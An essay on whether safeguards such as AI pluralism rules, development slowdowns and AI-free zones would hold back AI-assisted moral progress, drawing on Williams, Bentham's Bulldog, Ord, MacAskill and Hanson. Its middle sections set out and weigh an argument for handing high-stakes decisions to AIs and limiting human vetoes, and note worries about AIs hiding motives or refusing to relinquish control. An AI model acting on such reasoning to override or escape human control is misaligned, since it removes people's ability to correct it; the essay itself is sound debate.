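# Would Safeguards for Collective Reflection Block AI-Assisted Moral Progress?

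## What the safeguards are and what counts as moral progress

Safeguards for collective reflection are rules and institutions meant to keep AI from distorting how a society examines and revises its moral views through means such as argument, protest, politics and experiment. Proposals range from design standards for chatbots to a ban on building machines that outthink people. Critics object that these safeguards could also hold back AI-assisted moral progress, meaning improvements in a society's moral beliefs, norms or practices to which AI contributes by supplying arguments, aiding discussion or making decisions. The dispute is recent enough that *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress* (Tiribelli, 2024) described AI's effect on the moral progress of whole societies as underexplored.

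A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people, broadly representative of the public, to weigh evidence and agree on recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, reports that more than 1,000 such processes have run worldwide. Suppose an AI system is helping to prepare briefing papers for an assembly on food policy. Unasked, it produces a long argument that fish farming is gravely wrong: fish probably suffer, the farms hold enormous numbers of them, and people could eat something else. Nobody on the programme had thought to question fish farming. The assembly's rules admit arguments only from human beings, so the organisers leave the AI's argument out.

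The rule might protect the members' chance to reason for themselves, which is what they came to do. Chwalisz and colleagues compare the capacities that members exercise to muscles, which weaken without use, and they say that AI substitutes for human reasoning when it gives citizens ready-made conclusions. Scale is also a worry, because if one system writes the briefing papers for a thousand assemblies, an error in it, or a preference of the company that owns it, turns up in all of them.

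The rule could block a sound argument. Fish cannot testify, and perhaps no member will think of the point without help. If the argument is sound and the assembly recommends more fish farms, it will have given a grave wrong the authority of a fair procedure. Chwalisz and colleagues would probably write a narrower rule, since they list bringing up perspectives the group has overlooked as one of the uses of AI that strengthen deliberation.

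### Three safeguards and where they stand

A pluralism requirement is a rule that several AI systems, viewpoints or moral traditions must remain available, so that none dominates. Researchers have developed this idea furthest within single models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three designs, which it credits to Sorensen and colleagues. An Overton-pluralistic model answers a contested question with every reasonable perspective on it. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the mainstream finds acceptable. A steerable model adopts a particular group's perspective on request. A distributional model gives answers in roughly the proportions in which a population holds them. On fish farming, an Overton-pluralistic model would present several positions, a steerable model would answer as a Jain or a fisheries economist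 if asked, and a distributional model would condemn the practice about as often as the public does.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simple way to score the Overton design. Let H be the set of viewpoints on a question that people support or regard as defensible, and M the set that the model produces. Then

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|  and  Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

If H contains five views and the model lists eight, four of which match, coverage is 4/5 and validity is 4/8. Both numbers matter because a model can look more pluralistic by padding its list with views that nobody supports. H is the difficult part, because its contents depend on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible and how the judges handled their disagreements. H may omit an argument that almost nobody has considered yet, and a model that makes that argument then scores lower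 on validity. Whether the case against fish farming is included in H therefore depends on whether the judges ask what the mainstream accepts or what someone could reasonably argue.

Viewpoint-plural design so far consists mostly of methods and measures. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training even a single small model to represent multiple viewpoints. Some pluralism has emerged without any rule requiring it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes pluralism as the stance that current language models most commonly adopt, and warns that a model that seeks compromise can weaken serious moral constraints. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) objects that varied outputs are not the same as "procedural pluralism", in which the people affected have a say over the categories, the evidence and later revisions.

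A slowdown is a deliberate delay in building, deploying or relying on more capable AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists widely agree that developers will keep the technology safe and under control, and the public firmly supports its development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of left and right. The count later passed 71,000.

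The statement cites job loss, disempowerment, lost liberties, national security and possible extinction as reasons for a ban. It does not cite moral reflection, but a ban would allow more time for it and make public agreement a condition of going ahead. Some philosophers have a much longer delay in mind, the "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

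Governments have since moved mostly towards oversight rather than prohibition. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September 2026 with the names of 22 leaders and ministers. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and consideration of a new international institution. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed such calls and also asked for licensing, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. President Trump, meanwhile, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

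Two days after the leaders' call, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that goes further than the 2025 statement. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Fortune thought it unlikely to pass. A permanent ban would give up whatever moral help a superintelligent system could give, which the statement's conditional ban would only postpone. Stop the Race to Replace Humans still campaigns for the conditional version, and its *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats both conditions nearly word for word.

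An AI-free zone is a setting, such as a jury room or classroom, where people reason without AI. The legal scholar Antonio Pele proposed a right to "AI-free sanctuaries" in The Conversation in May 2023, taking the image from the churches and monasteries where persecuted people once found refuge. His manifesto has four provisional articles:

- People may opt out of AI support in sensitive areas, for as long as they choose.
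- Opting out brings no economic or social penalty.
- Everyone has a right to a final determination by a human being.
- Public authorities, working with civil society and companies, decide which areas (education and health are his examples) and which groups, such as children, need shielding from intrusive AI.

The proposal is milder than its name suggests. Pele says he does not want to prohibit AI systems, only to regulate some of their applications more strictly, and most of what he asks for is a personal right of refusal. But his reason bears directly on collective reflection, because he thinks people need to be able to switch AI off to keep their own moral judgement.

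Schools have gone further than him in one respect, by making the zone compulsory. New York City announced in September 2026 that it would bar generative AI for pupils through eighth grade, three months after Norway introduced a ban (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*). The New York rule covers only student-facing use and affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the city's enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). TechSpot's *New York City bans generative AI for elementary and middle school students* (2026) describes it as a one-year moratorium for 2026–27. The city announced the rule together with limits on screen time, so it is more a precedent for creating AI-free zones than for using them to protect moral debate.

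### What counts as moral progress

On the philosopher Dale Jamieson's minimal definition, moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. Federico Bina starts from this definition but finds it too vague, so he separates two possible meanings. The first is morally desirable change, whatever caused it. The second is progress in morality itself, in people's norms, beliefs and sentiments. If a cheap substitute drove every fish farm out of business without changing anyone's mind about fish, that would be progress only in the first sense. Several philosophers count only changes in moral capacities as real moral progress, but Hanno Sauer thinks the distinction isn't useful.

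There is a good case for considering changes in both belief and institutions. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that the two are deeply intertwined, and that progress is driven mainly by the social, economic and informational conditions under which people judge and act. If that is right, an AI system that changes who gets heard or what people know could affect moral progress more than one that argues well.

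The dominant picture of moral progress is the expanding circle, associated with Peter Singer, in which moral concern spreads from family and tribe to other nations, to women and other races, and on to animals. In *My first paper is out!*, Ruiz (2026) summarises his case that this picture is historically important but seriously incomplete, because it conflates how many beings count (the circle's width) with how much each counts (its depth). Singer's own view is a "Moral Cylinder", in which comparable interests weigh the same whoever has them, while Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view is a "Moral Cone", in which everyone may count but the weight falls off with distance. The two views can include the same beings and treat them very differently. Ruiz points out that women rarely counted for nothing, and much of the progress they won consisted in counting for more. The argument about fish farming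 looks similar, since many people would already grant that a fish counts for something, and the paper's disagreement with them is over how much.

The expanding-circle picture is also too narrow. Ruiz lists other kinds of moral progress: demoralization (ceasing to condemn what was never wrong), refinement of concepts, reordering of values, reform of institutions, and governance that anticipates future problems. Defenders of the circle could stretch the metaphor to cover all of these, but then "expanding the circle" becomes another name for moral progress and explains nothing about it. Ruiz instead proposes a pluralist account with inclusion as one part. Sauer's *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) had earlier taken a related position, recommending institutions that bypass the limits of human sympathy over attempts to extend it. A safeguard could therefore leave the widening of the circle alone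 and still obstruct another kind of progress, for instance by keeping out an argument that some ancient taboo has no basis.

Moral realists and anti-realists can both make sense of AI-assisted moral progress. Realists believe in moral facts and can hope that AI will detect them. *Meta-ethics and AI* calls this the "moral microscope" and reports the objection that, without a reliable way of knowing moral truths, AI may present a bias as a fact. Anti-realists need a different standard, most naturally the values that people already hold or would hold if they knew more and thought more consistently. Progress is then improvement by that standard, and the corresponding danger is that AI preserves people's biases as if they were considered attitudes. Neither view requires a picture of the perfect society. Bina borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which someone choosing between a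 Picasso and a Dalí gets no help from learning that the ideal painting is the Mona Lisa. Proceduralist theories go further and define progress by the kind of process that produces it.

### Three ways AI might assist

AI can give people arguments. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe a "Socratic" helper that supplies empirical support for different positions, clarifies concepts, checks the logic of arguments and makes people aware of their own limitations. In the fish case, this could mean giving evidence about pain, asking what "harm" covers, pointing out to someone who condemns battery cages that she has given no reason for exempting fish, and noting that people find it hard to sympathise with silent animals. An anti-realist can welcome all four kinds of help. The listener still judges for herself, unless she accepts the conclusion only because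 the system is usually right. That would be moral deference, which means adopting a view because a trusted source holds it, without grasping the reasons. The same text can lead one reader to understand the reasons and another to defer.

AI can also improve discussion among people without taking sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes software that sorts thousands of contributions into themes and keeps minority positions visible. An early use was Engaged California's consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents a prototype for disputes too polarised for ordinary dialogue, based on John Stuart Mill's account of what people learn from those who disagree with them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports such tools but acknowledges that the evidence shows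 only that components work in carefully designed settings, not that the tools perform reliably across deployments. Chwalisz and colleagues report a complaint from practitioners that when a model summarises a group's discussion and presents the result as "what you said", it puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions.

Alternatively, AI can make the decisions. Software agents already do this on a small scale when they learn a participant's stated preferences and then deliberate in that person's place. The largest-scale version is a handoff, in which humans transfer most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* backs AI that supports deliberation, but not AI that makes decisions.

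The safeguards affect these uses differently. The assembly's rule bars AI arguments but would allow AI translation. Pele's right to a human determination prevents AI from making the final decision, but leaves its arguments available to anyone who has not opted out. A pluralism requirement allows AI arguments if rival views are presented with them. The 2025 statement would not affect the system that wrote the paper on fish, but it would delay any contribution a far more capable successor might have made.

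### Protecting a process and protecting a conclusion

Critics and defenders of safeguards both worry about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. Critics fear that rules against AI influence would lock in today's values, and defenders fear that without such rules, AI would lock in the values of whoever builds it.

Whether a safeguard blocks moral progress depends largely on what it protects. It can protect the conditions under which people can challenge and change moral views (process protection), or it can protect particular views from change (conclusion protection). *Positive Alignment* (2026) comes close to process protection when it asks AI developers to preserve the conditions that any moral community needs in order to deliberate and evolve. But it also calls for anchoring AI to values that at least do not preclude liberty and pluralism, which is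 already a moral commitment. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reads Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls as agreeing that the conditions of deliberation matter as much as its outcomes.

A rule that barred AI arguments against fish farming but allowed AI arguments for it would protect a conclusion. The assembly's rule bars both, and any member may argue against fish farming in her own words, so the rule appears to protect the process. But it may still favour fish farming in practice. An accepted practice already has the support of an industry, customers and habit, while the case against it may, for now, exist only in the paper that the organisers left out. How much this matters depends on whether people would have thought of the argument without AI, and how soon.

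## The case that safeguards would prolong present wrongs

Critics of safeguards doubt that people would find arguments like the one against fish farming soon enough on their own, and history offers some support for that doubt. Williams (2015) argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that today's liberal societies are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it, because nearly every earlier society did. He uses "moral catastrophe" only for wrongdoing that is serious (closer to killing or enslavement than to insult), happens on a large scale, and involves many members of society. Slavery qualifies partly because people who owned no slaves bought what slaves produced.

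One of Williams's two arguments is an induction from the past. He thinks many of the people who carried out history's great wrongs believed in what they were doing, so sincerity is no protection. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They were right to count the abolition as progress, but had no idea how much remained to be done. Williams thinks his own generation is unlikely to be an exception. A generation free of grave moral error would probably have been raised by one that was almost free of it, and his parents grew up with racial segregation. Modern societies have universities, courts and a free press that the Romans lacked, which is a reason to expect moral catastrophes to be shorter, but hardly a reason to expect none.

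The other argument does not rely on history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 separate questions (abortion, prisons, world poverty and so on), that current practice is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, her confidence that none of the 15 practices is catastrophically wrong should be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is. This result depends heavily on independence. If the 15 possible errors exclude one another, the chance that one of them is real rises to 75 per cent, and if either all of them are real or none is, it falls to 5 per cent. Williams considers his figure conservative, since the real list is longer and some errors come in opposed pairs, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently.

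He writes for moral realists and concedes that giving up realism would rule out all these scenarios. But an anti-realist who measures progress by the values people would hold if they knew more can still worry that her society is far from living by them.

### Finding the wrong and being able to stop it

Someone who fears one particular wrong can hedge against it, for instance by giving up meat. Hedging is harder when people don't know which wrongs they are committing. A country may be fighting too many wars or too few, money spent guarding against one error can't be spent on another, and nobody can guard against a mistake that no one has thought of. Williams therefore recommends that societies learn to recognise and correct errors of any kind faster.

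Williams argues that recognising a wrong takes more than philosophy. In his example, a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to build nets that spare them. No dolphin benefits until someone combines this knowledge and the conclusion reaches the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them. Williams thinks the search for unrecognised wrongs warrants "war-scale sacrifice", since it was worth fighting wars to end slavery. He is willing to consider more austere living to pay for science and education, less privacy so that researchers can collect social data, and schools that concentrate on the most talented children.

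AI is not on his list, but critics of safeguards would understandably add it, because language models can easily bring together facts and principles from distant fields. A society willing to give up comfort and privacy for faster moral discovery would look odd refusing help from software.

Williams wants societies to save up for moral emergencies, as they stockpile for military ones, so that they can afford to end the wrongs they discover. For example, a switch to a vegan food system would force half a million American meat-processing workers to retrain. He also wants laws that later generations can change, and cites as a warning the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. Had the states ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have restored that power. He prefers sunset clauses, which end a policy automatically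 unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it.

This part of his advice counts against a permanent ban on superintelligence, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, but much less against New York's one-year classroom moratorium. It also counts against relying on AI in ways that people could not later undo. Williams admits that if societies take extreme enough measures for the sake of progress, those measures may need reversing.

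### Letting AI argue and letting AI decide

In the modest version of the objection to safeguards, AI systems should be free to present moral arguments to people, who then decide. In the strong version, AI systems should make the decisions themselves.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the strong version in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He repeats Williams's challenge to name one past society free of such crimes, and in a blog post that borrows Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, he counts factory farming as a catastrophe already under way. He proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to "philosophically reflective" AIs, which revise their own values in response to moral argument. He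 thinks an AI that faithfully preserved the values of the 21st century would be a disaster.

He expects AI to reason better about such decisions for several reasons. The evolutionary process that shaped people was not directed at virtue, whereas developers can aim directly for compassion and honesty in AI. Superintelligent systems would understand the non-moral facts better, and very rapid technological change may require some decisions faster than any human can make them. He also thinks that most moral neglect is thoughtless. Nearly all sentient beings are wild animals, and people have mostly failed to consider their suffering rather than weighed and dismissed it. A decision-maker that always asked what was right would at least not overlook them.

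Bentham's Bulldog argues that if humans stayed in charge and AI only advised them, they would ignore the advice. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he expects advice about wild animals to have no more effect. He adds that societies make the changes they mind least, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people most oppose correcting. Advice that people are free to refuse would therefore have the least effect on the errors where it could help most.

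The selection effect is plausible, but it does not show how to recognise a good correction. People would also resist an AI that had gone morally astray, and this would feel much the same to them as resisting a good correction.

His best-known chess comparison is with Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Giving a complete amateur a veto over Carlsen's moves would not improve them, and he thinks a human veto over a wiser AI would be no better. He grants that humans and chess engines working together could for a time beat stronger engines playing alone, so he wants a period of joint decisions first. The comparison accounts for how often each side is right, but not for how much harm their mistakes do. Suppose the AI is right in 90 per cent of its disagreements with humans. The veto is still worth keeping if the AI's mistakes in those disagreements do, on average, more than nine times as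 much harm as the humans' mistakes. That could easily be true if the veto applies only to irreversible decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog does not propose a handoff now. He sets six preconditions:

- **Alignment.** People have strong evidence, from the systems' conduct in important situations or from research into their internal workings, that they are not hiding other motives.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** The systems care about finding moral truths, sometimes hold moral views that people do not, and change their minds in response to evidence. Surveys of professional philosophers could help to establish this.
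- **No lock-in.** They do not try to fix in place whatever they happen to value at the time.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he says is not yet true of current AIs.
- **Intelligence.** They are capable enough for the decisions in question, and take over most decisions only once they are immensely superior to humans.
- **Testing.** They have already made good low-stakes decisions, for example in running a company, and have been through a period in which humans make the high-stakes ones mostly in consultation with AI.

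These conditions are themselves demanding safeguards. To prevent a power grab, he suggests that governments might hand over power only if the leading companies' separately built AIs converge on the same plan, which is close to a pluralism requirement. The testing period would delay reliance on AI, as a slowdown does. His worry is about action to prevent handoff altogether, and he says only that his argument should make people "somewhat worried" about short-term steps in that direction, because they lower the odds that handoff ever happens.

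He also wants an early handoff to be reversible, ideally through a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, by which humans could take back control. This is in tension with the selection effect. If people most resist the corrections they most need, they will want to call the convention just when the AIs impose one of those corrections. The power to end the handoff would then be, in effect, a power to veto corrections. But if the process proves unusable, the handoff is permanent. A reader commenting on Forethought's site predicts this outcome, arguing that no legal mechanism could compel vastly more intelligent systems to give up infrastructure they control. A waiting period or a high voting threshold might help a little by filtering out passing anger while leaving a way back. When he discussed the essay on Forethought's podcast, one topic was whether people should instead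 "tie ourselves to the mast".

### What each safeguard would cost

The objection to a pluralism requirement is that it gives prejudice an equal hearing. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should not mirror the full range of human values, because some of those values lead to corruption and failed states. For example, where bribery is ordinary, a model adapted to local norms would face pressure to help users manage informal payments. They propose minimum standards that no local preference can override: AI should be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Pluralism would apply only to disagreements that respect those limits.

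The floor would exclude prejudice that depends on false claims. It would do less to exclude wrongs that are legal and can be defended without false claims. Fish farming, for example, would easily meet it. Slaveholding in the American South of 1850 would have passed the test of lawfulness, though many of the claims made in its defense would have failed the test of accuracy. Kazeev and Phan say they do not regard every statute as just, but they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. A critic who follows Williams would see unjust laws as the main problem, because the catastrophes Williams has in mind are mostly things a society permits.

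How much a pluralism requirement protects prejudice also depends on its design. A distributional model presents views in proportion to how many people hold them, so a rare objection stays rare. An Overton-pluralistic model could present that objection alongside the majority view if its judges count it as reasonable, which helps a reformer with few followers. But this design protects prejudice later, when the better argument is already widely known and the model still presents the worse one as its equal.

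Slowing AI development would make the victims of present wrongs wait longer for any help AI could bring. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a verified slowdown between the United States and China and for much more openness from AI companies. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants the development spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The AI Futures Project argues that the extra time would let society deal with loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment. A critic will object that if superintelligence would have persuaded people to close factory farms, the slowdown would keep animals in them for years longer.

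AI-free zones may exclude the best criticism. In Williams's dolphin example, knowledge does no good until it reaches people who can act on it, and a rule against AI arguments in a citizens' assembly keeps those arguments from such people. The rule does less harm if members can consult AI beforehand, and less still in a classroom, where nobody is setting national policy. Only someone who wants AI to decide has reason to object to Pele's right to a final determination by a human being.

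### The price of a delay

A simple calculation shows what the argument about slowdowns turns on. Suppose that a present wrong does harm W each year, that a slowdown lasts D years, and that p is the chance that AI would have ended the wrong at once. The slowdown then has an expected cost of pWD. Suppose also that it cuts the chance of a permanent moral error of size L by q. It pays if

qL > pWD.

Let W = 1, so that one unit is a year of the present wrong, and let D = 10, p = 0.3, L = 1,000 and q = 0.01. The slowdown then prevents an expected loss of 10 but causes one of 3. These numbers are only illustrative, and changing just one of them can reverse the result.

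| Change to the first case | Expected benefit (qL) | Expected cost (pWD) | Does the slowdown pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| AI is certain to end the wrong (p = 1) | 10 | 10 | Breaks even |
| The delay lasts 40 years with no extra safety (D = 40) | 10 | 12 | No |
| The slowdown makes little difference to the risk (q = 0.002) | 2 | 3 | No |
| The permanent error is smaller (L = 200) | 2 | 3 | No |
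| The slowdown makes permanent error more likely (q = −0.01) | −10 | 3 | No, with a total loss of 13 |

The size of the present wrong matters less than it seems to. One possible permanent error is that the present wrong never ends. If it would otherwise last T years, then L = WT, and W cancels from both sides of the test, leaving qT > pD. A critic who shows that factory farming is ten times worse than people think therefore raises the estimated harm of delay and of lock-in equally.

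The figure for p is the chance that AI would identify the wrong multiplied by the chance that people would then stop it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the sequel to his essay, Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps 60 per cent odds that people could, at least in principle, build AIs able to answer the big moral questions correctly. If people acted on such a discovery half the time, p would be 0.3, as in the first case. But he expects them mostly to ignore it. If they acted one time in ten, p would be 0.06, and the expected harm from a ten-year slowdown would fall from 3 to 0.6. His pessimism about whether people would follow AI's advice therefore weakens the modest version of the objection, at least as it applies to slowdowns. If AI made the decisions, p could approach 0.6 and the expected harm could approach 6. But an AI in charge could also make permanent errors, so a delay spent making it safer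 might prevent more of them, and q might rise too.

A fixed q also does not show how long to wait. The 0.01 in the first case fits a risk that starts at 2 per cent and halves over the decade. Each extra year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than pW, here 0.3. If the risk halves every year, about six years of delay are worthwhile. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, about 19 years are. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, even the first year reduces the expected loss by just 0.2, so the slowdown should not start.

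Bostrom (2026) found a similar pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, using a more elaborate model of death and disease. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, while moderately slow progress justifies the longest waits. Under many of the parameter settings he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. That suggests a critic should care about when a slowdown comes as well as how long it lasts.

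Bostrom would accept far more risk than most supporters of a slowdown. In his simplest case, superintelligence would raise the remaining life expectancy of people alive today from 40 years to 1,400, so launching it would increase their expected lifespan unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeded about 97 per cent. But he deliberately counts only existing people and leaves digital minds aside. Much of the disagreement over slowdowns is about whom to count when estimating L. Someone who includes future generations will put L much higher, which strengthens the case for waiting.

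The last row of the table is the worst case for a slowdown, because the risk it was meant to reduce goes up while the victims wait. Careful countries might hold back while reckless ones carry on, and a temporary ban might create agencies and industries with an interest in keeping it. Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". q could also turn negative if the economist Robin Hanson is right that a long pause would make societies reason worse. When q is negative, no value of L can justify a slowdown, and a larger L makes the result worse.

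### Whether anyone could tell

Even an amateur can see that Carlsen is the better player, because Carlsen wins under rules they both accept. Moral decisions don't produce a result like that. So even if AI could reason better than people about right and wrong, people might not be able to tell when it did, and p in the calculation above depends partly on whether they could.

Bentham's Bulldog raises a version of this problem in his essay when he asks how people would know that what an AI endorses is really valuable. His answer is to ask the AI, once they have some assurance that it is good at philosophy. The whole difficulty then lies in getting that assurance, which is the subject of the sequel.

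One of his proposals there is an escalating ladder. Recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it, so human philosophers could assess AIs somewhat better than themselves, those AIs could assess the next generation, and so on. The assessors would grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. Small errors could accumulate over the generations. If each generation had an independent 95 per cent chance of judging the next one soundly, the chance that fifteen in a row did so would be 46 per cent, by the same arithmetic Williams applied to moral practices. Bentham's Bulldog raises a different doubt, that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case the process could lead to several different moralities. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, is sceptical that this sort of recursive self-evaluation works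 well enough.

Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan by Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the moral questions to the one that did best. Performance in those fields would substitute for a direct test of moral reasoning, which is missing. The plan works only if good reasoning about physics carries over to ethics, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it may not, since ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to start from.

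He would most trust answers on which very different methods agree. But agreement is evidence only to the extent that the methods could have disagreed, and systems that learned from much the same human writing may share its blind spots. If everyone in Williams's Rome had trained a different AI on Roman literature, the AIs might well have agreed about slavery. A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from a slaveholding society and see whether it came to condemn slavery without prompting. Success would be impressive, but it would show only that the model could reach a conclusion people now accept, not whether it could be trusted on a question nobody can yet answer.

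Some doubts are more basic. In another Forethought interview, the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed whether people must solve "metaphilosophy" (what philosophical reasoning is and why it works) before they can trust AI's answers to crucial questions about the long-run future. A reader of the handoff essay doubted that an AI with no body and no fear of extinction could reason morally at all. Bentham's Bulldog replied in the comments on Forethought's site that his claim was conditional, and that people should hand off if they have guarantees that the AI can do it.

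That reply makes the strong version easier to defend but less urgent. Nobody has such guarantees yet, so by his standard a rule against handoff doesn't currently block anything that should go ahead. The rule would do harm only if it stayed in force after the guarantees became available, and a sunset clause would reduce that danger.

The modest version needs no such guarantees. A member of the food assembly can read an AI's case against fish farming without knowing whether the AI is wiser than she is. She can look up the studies on pain, search for flaws in the reasoning, and ask the fish farmers for their response.

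## The case that a long pause would make societies reason worse

Checking an AI's argument in that way takes time, and a slowdown would give people more of it. The calculation of the losses from a slowdown mostly assumed that people would use the extra years as well as they use the present ones. Some critics expect people to use them worse. They argue that a society that holds back change for long enough loses incentives and habits that good moral reasoning depends on, which makes a permanent error more likely. Most of these critics are arguing against a proposal far more ambitious than any AI bill now before a legislature.

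### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both argued that humanity should spend a very long time working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three phases. People first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. They then undertake the long reflection, and afterwards they build the future they have decided on. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes passages in which the ultimate aim is a final answer to which future is best. Ord hopes for the true answer, if moral questions have one, and otherwise for the answer people would converge on after ideal reflection. If they never converge, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, which might mean dividing up the galaxies.

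MacAskill starts from much the same fear as Williams. His example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and took morality seriously, yet defended slavery. He wants people to find their own errors of that kind before carrying them to other stars.

*Long reflection*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, collects proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a 2018 interview in which MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He compares this with choosing a career, which deserves at least a few minutes' thought. The proportions are about right, since 10,000 years out of a billion is the same fraction as 48 minutes out of an 80,000-hour working life.

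In the notes to his book, Ord writes that life and progress in most areas would carry on, and he compares this to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields ran for centuries. He would delay only steps that could permanently determine much of the future, such as settling other solar systems or redesigning human biology. Before each step, people would need confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming at, but not a finished moral theory.

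In 2018 MacAskill also wanted AI systems to help by doing moral philosophy, offering people arguments and perhaps creating new kinds of moral experience, while people kept the final judgement or gave it up very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it. During the long reflection, people would therefore use AI as a source of arguments but postpone the handoff that Bentham's Bulldog wants.

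He has since become less committed to the reflection being long. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* he treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that with superintelligent help, the reflection might not take very long in calendar time.

### How a pause could become permanent

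Robin Hanson attacked the idea in October 2021. His argument has four steps:

1. Small local choices add up. People in many places make similar choices, and within a few decades the combined change is so broad that undoing it would cost an enormous amount, even where undoing it is possible in principle.
2. Anyone who wanted to prevent irreversible change for centuries would therefore have to restrain ordinary choices everywhere. That takes much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".
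3. People would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal.
4. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the proposal, and the regime might continue forever.

The third step matters more than it seems to, because a veto alone does not make a regime permanent. Every generation gets another chance to end it. If that chance is 10 per cent each time, the regime has about one chance in 38,000 of surviving a hundred generations. But if people grow so attached to the static world that the chance halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never ending. At this step Hanson's objection concerns reasoning as well as liberty, since people would be judging the regime with attitudes they had acquired by living under it.

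Hanson does not say how fast the attachment would grow. It would have little time to grow under the AI Futures Project's plan, which delays superintelligence only until 2040. He also concedes that societies might manage to slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to think about especially important steps. A slowdown of about a decade that applies only to the most capable AI nearly fits that description.

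In August 2020, Felix Stocker asked whether humanity could ever reach a long reflection, keep it going, or find the answer it was looking for. To reach it, according to the EA Forum's summary of his argument, people would have to remove almost all existential risk, which they could hardly do without making large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. Those are the decisions the long reflection is meant to consider. Stocker thinks that keeping it going would require authoritarian institutions strong enough to stop individuals and groups from acting in their own interest. He also doubts that anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and he asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would ever want to stop.

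That last question raises a different danger from Hanson's, a contented majority. A lower voting threshold would remove the veto of Hanson's small group, but it would do nothing about such a majority.

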